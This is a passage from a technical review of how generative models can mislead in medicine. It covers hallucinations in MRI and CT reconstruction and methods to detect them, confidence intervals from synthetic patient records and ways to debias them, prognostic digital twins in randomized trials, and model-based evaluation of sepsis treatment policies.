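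They also replaced the central ventricle in 2,000 scans with one from another patient, and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. The network receives almost the same measurements for both images in a pair, so in theory its error on the image it reconstructs less accurately can't fall below about D/2. The actual error was rarely that low, but it was of the same order of magnitude. The reconstruction usually matched neither image.

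The pasting method suits a doctor with a specific question, such as whether the scan could have missed a cyst at a particular spot. It requires knowing A, and it cannot be used to find a disease the doctor has not thought of. The tests also combined the signals of several receiver coils into one, which simplifies how a real scanner works.

### Checking an image against the measurements

Without a reference image, the obvious way to check a reconstruction x̂ for hallucinations is to compute what the scanner would have measured from it, Ax̂, and compare that with the actual measurements y. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) simulated low-quality versions of 1,450 brain MRI slices and restored each one three times with a diffusion model. One restoration was normal, one contained hallucinations that fail this test, and one contained hallucinations that pass it. The table gives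 the mean squared errors inside the altered regions.

| Restoration | Error in the measurements | Error in the image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Hallucination that contradicts the measurements | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Hallucination that fits the measurements | 0.003 | 0.041 |

Hallucinations of the last kind fitted the measurements better than the normal restorations did, even though their image error was almost twice as large. Expert readers cannot replace the test. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from the normal ones were right 50.5% of the time. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, their Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

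Networks can also produce hallucinations of the first kind after a tiny change in the measurements. Buğday and colleagues searched for changes that would make a network draw a short white line in the middle of the image without altering the rest. They limited the change in each measurement to 10⁻⁶ and attacked two networks, a U-Net and a VarNet, on knee and brain scans from fastMRI. They compared the images before and after the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), on which a drop of 20 decibels means a tenfold larger pixel error. When they used a plain Fourier transform instead of a network, the two images were almost identical, and the PSNR averaged 50 to 62 decibels. The networks' reconstructions averaged 26 to 42 decibels. Standard measures of image quality could not reliably separate good reconstructions from those with hallucinations.

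For the U-Net on brain scans, structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, fell to 0.68. One short line should hardly affect this measure, so the damage probably spread well beyond the line. Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, but their experiment does not support this, because they searched for the most harmful change and noise points in a random direction. With 100,000 measurements, the component of a random change along any one direction is typically about 1/300 of the change's length. Buğday and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether older algorithms without neural networks are any more stable.

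Re-measuring should expose much of such a white line, because the image changes a lot while the measurements hardly change. The difficulty is deciding how large a mismatch noise can explain. For CT, Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, derive a limit with a guarantee. The scanner takes views from one angle after another. After each view, a network reconstructs the image and predicts the next view. Let p_x(y_s) be the probability of the photon counts in view s if the image is x, and let x̂_{s−1} be the reconstruction from the views before it. They define

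L(x) = −Σ log p_x(y_s) and β = −Σ log p_{x̂_{s−1}}(y_s),

and the confidence region contains every image x with L(x) ≤ β + log(1/δ). For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(1/δ) is about 3.

The proof uses the product of the ratios p_{x̂_{s−1}}(y_s)/p_{x*}(y_s) over all the views so far, where x* is the true image. Each ratio has a mean of 1 given the earlier views, because averaging over the true distribution cancels the denominator. By Ville's inequality, the product has at most a probability of δ of ever exceeding 1/δ, and the region excludes the true image only when that happens. The guarantee therefore holds for each individual patient, whatever the training data, and the only source of chance is the photon noise. A badly trained network predicts the views poorly, which raises β and makes the region larger, but the probability of excluding the true image is still at most δ.

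Gätzner and Kirschner tested the method on simulated measurements of lungs, computer chips and composite materials, with 100 images of each and ten repetitions of the noise. For every reconstruction method, the region excluded the true image in at most 5% of runs. A diffusion model gave the smallest regions. For chips at high radiation doses, these regions usually excluded a copy of the true image rotated by only 1°.

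The regions are nevertheless loose. For the chips at the highest dose, β was about 44,000 above L(x*), so an image could fit the data 44,000 nats worse than the truth and stay inside the region. Each run had 24,320 measurements (190 views of 128 detector readings). A flaw in the image could shift 950 of them by nine standard deviations of their noise without putting the image outside the region.

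They also used the region to flag samples from diffusion models, including two versions in which the measurements only weakly influenced the sampling. The flagged samples had a clearly lower PSNR than the rest. But the guarantee only limits how often the test flags a true image, and Gätzner and Kirschner caution that an image inside the region may still contain artifacts. In the rare-lesion example, L(x) is the same with and without the lesion, so the region contains both images or neither.

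One can turn the region into an uncertainty map by giving each pixel an interval from its lowest to its highest value among the images in the region. These intervals contained the true value for about 99% of pixels but were very wide. In a second experiment, which measured all the angles at every step, the spread of a U-Net ensemble gave the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value most often.

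### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to attach a guarantee to a network's output, without a model of the scanner. It uses a calibration set of patients whose correct answers are known. Suppose a network estimates tumour volume from accelerated scans, and 99 earlier patients also had full scans that show the true volume. The hospital sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 2 millilitres, the hospital reports the next patient's estimate as plus or minus 2 millilitres, with 90% coverage. In general, with n calibration patients and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

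The argument requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however poor the network is, because a poor network gets wider intervals.

Conformal coverage is guaranteed on average over the population, not for specific objects (Gätzner and Kirschner). A method could cover 94% of common cases but only 14% of a rare group that makes up 5% of patients, and its overall coverage would still be 90%.

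In a population like the training set, where 0.1% of patients have the rare lesion, a program that answers "no lesion" for everyone is right 99.9% of the time. It meets a 95% coverage guarantee despite being wrong about every patient who has the lesion. At the clinic, where patients are not exchangeable with the calibration set and 10% have the lesion, coverage falls to 90%, below the guarantee. This drop of 9.9 percentage points equals the total variation distance between the two populations if they differ only in their share of lesions. Recalibrating on the clinic's own patients would restore 95% average coverage, but the measurements cannot distinguish patients with the lesion from those without it, so the program would have to answer "lesion or no lesion" for everyone.

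### Comparing with a complete scan

Before a hospital uses a program, developers can test it on patients who had a complete scan. They discard part of the measurements, reconstruct the image and compare it with the full version. Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), propose a test called sFRC for finding hallucinations in such pairs. They compare small patches, because a false detail hardly affects an average over the whole image. For each patch they calculate the Fourier ring correlation,

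FRC(q) = Σ f₁f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² Σ|f₂|²),

where f₁ and f₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two versions, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all frequencies in a ring around q. The correlation is usually close to 1 for coarse patterns and falls towards fine detail, where noise dominates. The test flags a patch if the correlation drops below a set level at too low a frequency. Kc and colleagues chose the limits using hallucinations that they had marked by hand or located with an earlier null-space method.

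The CT experiment used a GAN trained on scans of six patients to sharpen images with a quarter of the normal resolution in each direction. The researchers ran it on 188 images of another patient, divided into 12,032 patches. When the images had the same smooth finish as the training data, the test flagged 451 patches, or 3.7%. With a sharper finish absent from that data, it flagged 787, or 6.5%. In one flagged patch, the GAN had changed fat into air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where it does not belong, so this error could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

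A newer GAN had a better PSNR on the sharp images, 36.1 decibels against 33.7, but the test flagged 901 of its patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. They also set the CT limits using examples they marked in scans of the test patient, and every CT rate comes from that same patient.

The MRI experiment used brain scans of four children, with 196 patches in total, and a U-Net trained on adults.

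| Reconstruction | Patches flagged |
|---|---:|
| Plain Fourier transform, full measurements | 2 (1%) |
| Plain Fourier transform, half of the measurements | 22 (11%) |
| Plain Fourier transform, a third of the measurements | 60 (31%) |
| U-Net, a third of the measurements | 43 (22%) |
| Older algorithm without a neural network, a third of the measurements | 42 (21%) |

The researchers and a medical officer reviewed the flagged patches, and nearly all had an anomaly, such as a lost sulcus or thickened grey matter. But the test also flags errors that are not hallucinations. In the CT experiment, it flagged 37% of patches after simple interpolation, which blurs an image but doesn't add anatomy. A flag therefore means a patch differs from the reference at medium frequencies, and someone still has to look at the patch. The test missed some distorted regions, and it cannot help with a new patient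 who has had only the accelerated scan.

### What regulators require

In the United States, most reconstruction software reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market and has the same intended use. If the technology is different, the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new product is as safe and effective as the existing one and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The data do not always have to come from a clinical study.

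The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation. The manufacturer must specify and justify how much clinical evidence the device needs, and keep collecting data after the device goes on sale. The EU's AI Act also calls for test data that represent the intended use, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither the 510(k) procedure nor the Medical Device Regulation sets a maximum rate of hallucinated anatomy.

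The usual evidence is poorly suited to measuring how often a model adds or removes anatomy. Kc and colleagues sort this evidence into three groups. Image-quality scores such as PSNR average over the whole image. Measurements on phantoms, which are test objects with simple shapes, cannot show how a network will alter a patient's anatomy. Studies in which readers look for lesions come closest, but each covers only the task its designers chose.

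The choice of patients matters as much as the kind of test, because a program that erases every rare lesion can still give accurate results for nearly everyone in a random sample. To show with 95% confidence that a program erases fewer than 1% of such lesions, a manufacturer would need to test it on about 300 patients who have one, and the program would have to preserve every lesion.

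## Generated patients in medical research

A hospital may publish generated patient records in place of real ones so that outside researchers can work without seeing anyone's file. In a clinical trial, a drug company may use a model to predict how each participant would have fared without the drug. Errors in this generated data can mislead a whole study, not just the doctor reading one scan, as a faulty reconstruction does. The study's result may then change the treatment of people whose records the model never received.

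### Why the usual confidence interval is too narrow

The statistician Donald Rubin proposed synthetic records in 1993 to protect privacy. Today a hospital can train a deep generative model on its patients' records, generate new records and release only the new ones. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) warn in their review, *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, that analysing generated records as if they were real observations can lead to bias and invalid inference.

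Suppose a hospital has records for 500 patients, and a researcher wants to know the average blood pressure in the population they come from. Blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. With the real records, the standard error would be 20/√500, or 0.89 mmHg, and the 95% confidence interval would be the average plus or minus 1.75 mmHg. If the hospital instead releases 50,000 generated records, the usual formula gives a standard error of 20/√50,000, or 0.089 mmHg. The interval is then plus or minus 0.175 mmHg, which is ten times narrower even though the hospital has measured no additional patients.

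The error of the generated average s̄ has three parts:

s̄ − μ = (s̄ − μ_q) + (μ_q − ȳ) + (ȳ − μ).

Here μ_q is the mean of the learned distribution, ȳ is the average of the 500 real patients, and μ is the population mean. The first part comes from the random draw of records and has variance σ²/m. The second is the model bias. The third depends on which 500 patients the hospital happened to have and has variance σ²/n. The usual formula covers only the first part, which is the only one that shrinks when the hospital generates more records.

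Without model bias, the correct standard error would be σ√(1/m + 1/n), which is the usual one multiplied by √(1 + m/n). Raab and colleagues proposed this correction in 2016. Here the multiplier is √101, or about 10, which widens the interval to plus or minus 1.76. Without the correction, the "95%" interval would contain the true mean only 15% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would reject a true hypothesis about the mean 85% of the time.

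The correction does not account for model bias. If μ_q is 1 mmHg above ȳ, all 50,000 records share that error. The usual interval then contains the true value about 8% of the time, and the corrected interval about 80%.

### Why deep generators converge slowly

Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, tested such intervals by treating 45,222 people from a United States census dataset as the whole population. About 200 times, they drew a sample of 5,000, trained a generator on it and produced 5,000 synthetic records. They compared Synthpop, which fits conventional statistical models one variable at a time, with CTGAN, a GAN for tables. The figures show how often a 95% interval contained the population value.

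| Records | Mean age, usual interval | Mean age, corrected | Effect of age on income, usual interval | Effect of age on income, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |
| Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

When there are as many generated records as real ones, the correction factor is √2, and theory predicts that the usual interval will contain the truth 83% of the time. Synthpop's result for mean age fits this almost exactly, but this was an easy case because Synthpop resampled the real ages. CTGAN's estimates of mean age were only 1.6% too low on average, but they varied about 16 times as much between repetitions as the usual formula predicts, so correcting by √2 hardly helped.

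The standard error of an average normally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as many patients make it ten times smaller. Decruyenaere and colleagues estimated how fast it shrinks with generated patients, using a simulation with five clinical variables and between 50 and 5,000 patients. With CTGAN, the error in the share of patients on a therapy shrank in proportion to n^(−0.19), so a hundred times as many patients made it only 2.4 times smaller. The usual formula still made the confidence interval ten times narrower, so intervals would understate the error more for larger hospitals. For mean age, the usual standard error was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000.

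This happens because a deep generator has to smooth the data to avoid memorizing individual patients, and training sets the amount of smoothing to suit the distribution as a whole. That amount may still shift the average age by a year, in a different direction each time someone trains the model. Decruyenaere and colleagues call this regularization bias. They did not test diffusion models or large language models but expect the same problem in both.

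In the simulation, CTGAN also lost relationships between variables. Even with 5,000 patients, the effect of age on death was on average 98% too small in its records, and the effect of the therapy on death disappeared. A researcher with only these records would probably conclude that the therapy did nothing. Decruyenaere and colleagues had tuned CTGAN with a measure that compares one variable at a time, which may have worsened the loss. They also gave Synthpop an advantage by telling it which variables depend on which.

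### Shifting the records to cancel the bias

The hospital has both the generator and the real patients' data, so it can estimate the model bias, which the researcher cannot see. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) do this in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, using the influence function of the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

Let θ(q) be the value of that quantity under the learned distribution. Replace a small fraction ε of the generated patients with patients who all have the value x. The quantity changes by about ε·φ(x, q), and φ is the influence function. For a mean, the new value is (1 − ε)θ(q) + εx, so

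φ(x, q) = x − θ(q).

Averaging φ over the target distribution p gives a first-order estimate of the change in θ on moving all the way from q to p:

θ(p) − θ(q) ≈ E_p[φ(x, q)].

The hospital does not know p, so it averages φ over its real patients instead. For the mean, this gives ȳ − θ(q), the gap between the real average and the generator's. If the real patients average 140 mmHg and a million generated ones average 143, the hospital subtracts 3 mmHg from every generated blood pressure before release and does not have to retrain the model.

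The variance of the estimate is then about (1/m + 1/n)·E[φ²], so multiplying the naive standard error by √(1 + m/n) corrects it. In the example, 50,000 shifted records give an interval of ±1.76, compared with ±1.75 from the real records. Generating more records can bring the estimate's precision closer to that of the real analysis, but never above it.

A regression coefficient takes more work. Suppose the researcher wants the effect of a therapy A on blood pressure Y among patients at the same disease stage X. The coefficient is

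θ = E[(A − E[A|X])(Y − E[Y|X])] / E[(A − E[A|X])²].

The hospital evaluates this formula on its real patients, using the generator's predictions for E[A|X] and E[Y|X], and subtracts the generator's coefficient to get b. It then adds b·(A − E[A|X]) to each generated blood pressure. If the formula gives −20 mmHg on the real patients and the generator's coefficient is −14, b is −6. When half the patients at each stage receive the therapy, A − E[A|X] is 0.5 for treated patients and −0.5 for the others. The adjustment lowers treated patients' blood pressures by 3 and raises the others' by 3, which widens the difference between the groups by 6 mmHg and leaves the average at each stage unchanged.

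This requires a generator that can produce patients at a given stage. The error in the generator's predictions must also shrink faster than n^(−1/4) for the leftover error to be negligible. With one of the two sets of training settings, CTGAN's exponents for these predictions were only 0.14 to 0.23, below the required 0.25.

Decruyenaere and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with CTGAN and TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tabular data. They used 250 datasets at each of five sample sizes. The table shows the exponents that describe how quickly the standard error shrank as the sample size grew, where 0.5 is normal.

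| Estimate | CTGAN, unshifted | CTGAN, shifted | TVAE, unshifted | TVAE, shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean age | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Effect of therapy on blood pressure | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

Before the shift, the intervals for mean age contained the true mean less often as the sample grew, even with the factor √2. After the shift, they contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size with both generators. The intervals for the effect of the therapy also contained the true value about 95% of the time after the shift with TVAE. With CTGAN, they contained it more often than before, but still less than 95% of the time. Decruyenaere and colleagues suspect that the remaining error arose because they trained and corrected each generator on the same patients, although the theory requires separate ones.

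They also used real data from the International Stroke Trial, treating its 19,285 complete cases as the population. Aspirin lowered the risk of death within six months by 0.9 percentage points. The team drew samples of 500 patients, generated 500 records from each sample and computed an interval for this difference. Seven of the first 15 intervals from unshifted records missed the true value. All 15 from shifted records contained it, though this would also happen about one time in eleven with a method that had only 85% coverage. Over 100 repetitions, intervals for the death rate in the aspirin group also had coverage close to 95% after the shift.

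The main limitation is that the hospital must know in advance which analyses researchers will run. In the stroke example, the team knew the question and shifted each treatment group separately. Suppose a hospital corrects only the overall average. Half of its patients are women, and the generated blood pressures are 6 mmHg too high for women and correct for men. Subtracting 3 mmHg from every reading corrects the average, but women's readings are still 3 mmHg too high and men's are now 3 mmHg too low, so a researcher studying men would have been better off with the unshifted records.

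Shifting can also produce impossible patient records. If a record codes death as 1 and survival as 0, and the generated death rate is 3 percentage points too high, the shifted values are 0.97 and −0.03. These values have the right average but are useless in a program that requires 1 or 0. Decruyenaere and colleagues suggest that importance weights might make one release usable for several analyses, but they have not tested this.

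### Several generators instead of one

A hospital that does not know which analyses researchers will run can at least show them how much the generated records depend on a single training run. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) proposes a method called Deep Generative Ensemble. The hospital trains several generators on the same patients from different random starts and publishes a separate dataset from each. To predict an outcome, a researcher trains one model on each dataset and averages the models' predictions.

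They tested this with CTGAN on six datasets, including Mexican Covid-19 records, a cancer registry and two artificial sets of points in a plane. The table gives the AUROC on original records that the generators had not used.

| Training data | Covid-19 | Average of six datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real records | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| One generated dataset | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| One generated dataset, 20 programs averaged | 0.895 | 0.897 |
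| 20 generated datasets merged into one | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| 20 generated datasets kept separate | 0.942 | 0.929 |

Averaging 20 programs trained on one dataset helped much less than using 20 datasets, so most of the gain came from the variety of generators. Five generators were enough to reach an average of 0.920. The ensemble's lead over real records is less impressive because it apparently compares the average of 20 programs with a single program.

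A program can also be tested more fairly on records from other generators. When van Breugel and colleagues trained a program on part of a generated dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.841 on average across five datasets, compared with 0.738 on held-out original records. The program had learned the generator's mistakes, and the test records contained the same ones. Testing on the other generators' records gave a closer estimate, 0.724. On the Covid-19 data, however, both methods underestimated the program's performance, and using the other generators' records did so by more.

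The ensemble does not solve the confidence interval problem, and van Breugel and colleagues leave statistical analyses to future work. All its generators are trained on the same patients, so their disagreement does not measure the errors they share. If each generator reproduced the 500 patients' average blood pressure perfectly, they would agree exactly, but that average would still have a standard error of 0.89 mmHg.

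Older statistical methods for releasing multiple synthetic datasets account for the limited number of patients. Abdel-Azim and colleagues explain that these methods draw new model parameters from the posterior distribution for each release, so the releases differ more when there are fewer patients. With a deep network, the hospital would have to approximate the posterior. Each additional release also increases the risk of revealing something about a real patient.

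### Rare groups and mixed samples

Generators have the least data on small groups. In the Covid-19 data, van Breugel and colleagues defined these groups by the rarer categories of each variable. A program trained on one generated dataset was about as accurate overall as one trained on real records, but less accurate for most of the small groups. The ensemble was more accurate for these groups than the program trained on real records. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, since the 20 generated datasets together were 20 times the size of the real one.

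A hospital can also use a generator to produce only patients from a small group. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe several methods for this, from interpolation between similar patients to diffusion models that accept a diagnosis as input. The extra records may help to train a prediction program, but they do not add evidence about the group. If 20 of the hospital's 500 patients have a rare disease and the hospital generates 2,000 more like them, the correction factor for that group is again √101. A model may do better by using data from the other 480 patients, but this assumes that the rare disease resembles the common ones.

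Generators trained on previously released synthetic data may also misrepresent rare patients. Abdel-Azim and colleagues cite work in which language models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost diversity and misrepresented the tails of the original distribution.

Researchers can add generated patients to real ones, but adding too many can make confidence intervals unreliable. Suppose a researcher has 500 real patients, and a generator trained elsewhere produces patients whose average blood pressure is 1 mmHg too high. Adding 100 generated patients biases the combined average by 0.17 mmHg and narrows the confidence interval from ±1.75 to ±1.60, which still contains the true average about 94% of the time. Adding 4,500 biases the average by 0.9 and narrows the interval to ±0.55, which contains the true average 11% of the time. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented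 Inference* (2026) estimates how many generated records can be added, at any given weight per record, before the intervals become unreliable. That number depends on the difference between real and generated data, which is usually unknown.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) presents a method for studies that have no real data. The method measures the generator's errors on earlier tasks where real data were available, and uses them to set the width of the interval for the new study. This resembles conformal prediction, with whole studies in place of patients. The experiments used opinion surveys and evaluations of AI systems. To use the method, a hospital would need a series of comparable past studies, which would not exist for a new disease.

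### Predicted outcomes in randomized trials

In drug development, a digital twin is usually a model's prediction of how a particular trial participant would fare without the new drug. Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, distinguishes five uses by how much of the trial's data the model generates. They range from generating one number per participant to generating every patient and outcome in a simulated trial. Yang, who works for the drug company AbbVie, considers generating one number per participant the most mature use.

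PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment) is a method of this first kind. A company trains a model on patients who received a placebo or standard care in earlier studies. It fixes the model, then uses each new participant's measurements from before treatment to predict the outcome without the drug. This prediction is the prognostic score S. The trial itself still assigns real people at random to the drug or to a control group, and measures everyone's outcome Y. The analysis then fits

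Y = β₀ + τT + βS + error,

where T is 1 for the drug and 0 for control, and τ is the effect of the drug.

Randomization protects the estimate from errors in the model. With bars for group averages, and 1 and 0 for the drug and control groups, the estimated effect is

τ̂ = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − β(S̄₁ − S̄₀).

The first bracket is the ordinary comparison between the groups. The second corrects for chance differences in how ill the participants were at the start. Random assignment does not depend on the score, so S̄₁ − S̄₀ is zero on average, however the model computes S. If the model predicts outcomes 10 points too high for everyone, both averages rise by 10 and the difference stays the same. If it is wrong only about women, the error affects both groups equally on average, because women are equally likely to be in either. τ̂ is therefore exactly unbiased for any fixed β. In practice, the analysis estimates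 β from the same trial, which can introduce a small bias that disappears as the trial grows.

A good score makes the estimate more precise. Let σ and σ_S be the standard deviations of Y and S within each group, and ρ their correlation. What remains of the outcome after the adjustment has variance

Var(Y − βS) = σ² − 2βρσσ_S + β²σ_S².

The variance is smallest at β = ρσ/σ_S, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, so a trial that would have needed 1,000 participants could reach the same precision with about 750. If the score is useless, ρ and the best β are both zero, and the trial is about as precise as it would have been without the score.

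Actual correlations have been lower. In an Alzheimer's trial that *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) reanalysed, the scores correlated at 0.34 to 0.38 with two measures of the disease, which corresponds to reductions of 12% to 14%. Yang cites another Alzheimer's trial with reductions of about 9% to 15%.

These figures also overstate the advantage over current practice, because many trials already adjust for participants' results on the same test at the start. In the 2024 reanalysis, adding that baseline result to the prognostic score lowered the variance by about a further 6%, so the score had missed some of the information in that one measurement. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020), which introduced the method, compared it with the usual adjustment on an existing trial. The new method's standard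 errors were no larger, and the estimated effects hardly changed.

An overly optimistic model can still do harm if a company relies on it to shrink the trial. Suppose the company wants a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect and, expecting a correlation of 0.5, enrols 750 people instead of 1,000. If the correlation turns out to be 0.36, that chance falls to about 85%. The trial is then more likely to miss a useful drug, though the risk of a useless drug appearing to work doesn't increase.

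Yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, need a different analysis. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) extends the method to them and tests it in simulations. For these outcomes, adjusting for prognosis can change the quantity being estimated. Suppose half of the participants have a 20% chance of recovery without the drug and half have 80%, and the drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 4 in both halves. The chances rise to 50% and 94%. Over all participants, recovery rises from 50% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.6. Both numbers are correct, but 4 is the effect among patients with the same prognosis and 2.6 is the effect across the whole trial population.

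### Replacing the control group

A company could save far more by giving everyone the drug and comparing them with generated controls. Let f(X) be the model's prediction for a patient with baseline measurements X. The estimated effect is then the average of Y − f(X) over the treated patients. Its bias is the average of

E[Y(0)|X] − f(X),

where Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have had without the drug. (Yang prints this with the opposite sign.) The model's average error enters in full, because no second group has the same error to cancel it.

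Suppose Alzheimer's patients in older studies got worse by 5 points on a test over 18 months, but today's patients get worse by only 4 because care has improved. A company gives 400 people a useless drug and compares their results with the predictions of a model trained on the older studies. They get worse by 4 points on average, the model predicts 5, and the drug appears to reduce the decline by a point. If the differences between outcome and prediction have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 0.4, and about 70% of such trials would find a statistically significant benefit. With 1,600 people, nearly all of them would. In a randomized trial with the same faulty model, the prediction would be a point too high in both groups, so the error would cancel when the groups were compared.

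This is dataset bias. Researchers would not detect it by testing the model on held-out patients from the older studies, and they cannot detect it from the trial's own data because everyone in the trial is given the drug. A mismatch in definitions has the same effect. For example, a model trained only on patients who kept taking their assigned treatment predicts a different outcome from the one measured in a trial that also counts patients who stopped.

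Some designs keep a smaller control group and add generated patients to it. If generated patients make up half of the weight in the control average, half of the bias remains, which is half a point in the example. The company can at least check the model against the real controls.

### The regulators' positions

The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines accepted PROCOVA for the main analysis of randomized trials with continuous outcomes, such as test scores, in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)*, adopted in September 2022. The committee confirmed that unbiased estimates, confidence interval coverage and control of false positives do not depend on how well the prognostic model performs. A company may also plan a smaller trial if it allows for uncertainty about the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, and if the trial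 stays large enough for its other purposes.

The committee did not approve any procedure for building the prognostic model. It could not say whether prediction would work in every disease, and warned that past outcomes may not predict future ones once treatments change. Companies must measure the correlation on data not used to build the model, and justify choosing PROCOVA over ordinary adjustment. The committee considers the method one of several acceptable options.

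The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on covariate adjustment in 2023, which Yang reads as supporting the same use. Under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI, as Yang describes it, the evidence a company must provide depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In 2026 the FDA and EMA issued joint principles for good AI practice in drug development, and a European group is drafting guidance on AI in clinical trials. According to Yang, neither the 2025 nor the 2026 document endorses any particular use of digital twins.

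Replacing the control group with generated patients to support an approval ranks high on both of the FDA's criteria, and the EMA's opinion does not cover it. The applicant behind PROCOVA itself told the EMA that a related practice, borrowing control patients from earlier studies, increases a trial's power but cannot strictly control the rate of false positives, and is therefore less suitable for the large trials that decide whether a drug reaches the market.

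## Treatment choices and forecasts based on simulated patients

Trials that use digital twins still assign the drug at random. Hospitals also want to compare treatments that no trial has compared, using only the records of past patients. A generative model trained on those records can simulate how patients might respond to a new way of treating them. Similar models forecast the illnesses a patient will develop under the usual care. Both uses sample possible futures, but comparing treatments also requires knowing the treatments' effects, which the records may not be enough to determine.

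### Testing a treatment policy on old records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), adjusting both doses as the patient's condition changes. Grover and colleagues named healthcare as a use for bias correction, and two of the three papers they cited for this use were about treating sepsis.

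A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a, such as a pair of doses, for a patient in state s. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from data collected under another, which here means the doctors' own decisions. Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that a patient in state s who receives a is in state s′ at the next time step. The probability of a whole course of illness τ is then

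p(τ) = η(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ),

where η is the distribution of starting states. Each course has a return, for example 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and the value of a policy is its average return.

P is unknown, so researchers train a generative model P_θ on the recorded transitions. They start from a real patient's condition, let the new policy choose the doses, draw the next state from the model, and repeat. They then estimate the policy's value by averaging the return over many simulated patients, without treating anyone.

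Researchers can also evaluate a new treatment policy without a model, by giving more weight to real patients whose doses the policy would have been likely to choose. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, used a version of this method to compare a learned policy with that of doctors at 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They divided the records into four-hour steps up to 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. This method is limited because few patients match the new policy at every step. If the policy recommends a single pair of doses at each step, and doctors independently choose the same pair half of the time, only one patient in 4,096 would match over 12 steps, or about four among 17,000. Simulation avoids this shortage, but errors in the model then affect the estimate.

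### Errors that compound and weights that multiply

Suppose the model's prediction of blood pressure is 1 mmHg too high at every four-hour step. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so after two days the error is 12 mmHg if the errors simply add up. If the illness amplifies any difference by 10% per step, the error reaches 21 mmHg. If the body corrects 20% of it per step, the error never exceeds 5 mmHg. In all three cases, testing the model only one step ahead would show an error of 1 mmHg.

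The policy also responds to the simulated blood pressure, so a simulated patient who seems to be recovering may get less vasopressor than a real one would. The simulation can then reach combinations of state and dose that are rare in the records.

Grover and colleagues correct for such errors with importance weights, which they estimate with a classifier as they did for images. The classifier compares a real transition (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) with one in which the model has generated the last state. The starting state and the policy's choices have the same probability in the real and simulated courses, so they cancel. The weight of the whole trajectory is the product of the stepwise density ratios:

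w(τ) = ∏ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) / P_θ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

A simulated patient with a ratio of 1.1 at each of 20 steps has a weight of 6.7, and one with a ratio of 0.9 at each step has a weight of 0.12. The first counts 55 times as much as the second, although the model was only slightly wrong at every step. Patients with the same ratio at every step are rare if the steps are independent. When each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, 100 simulated patients are about as informative as 82 unweighted ones after 20 steps, and as 37 after 100 steps. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, they are only about as informative as one unweighted patient after 20 steps.

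Errors in the classifier multiply too. If it overestimates every ratio by 5%, the weight is 28% too high after five steps and 165% too high after 20. Self-normalization would cancel this if all the courses had the same length, but patients die or leave intensive care at different times. A patient with a 20-step stay would count about twice as much as they should relative to one with a five-step stay.

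In 2019, Grover and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They collected data with one policy and trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict the robot's movements. They then used the ensemble to estimate the return of a second policy. They could measure the true return by running the second policy in the simulator. Each estimate used 100 runs of 100 steps.

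| Robot | True return | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected estimate | Only first 80 steps corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 | 25.7 | 47.6 |
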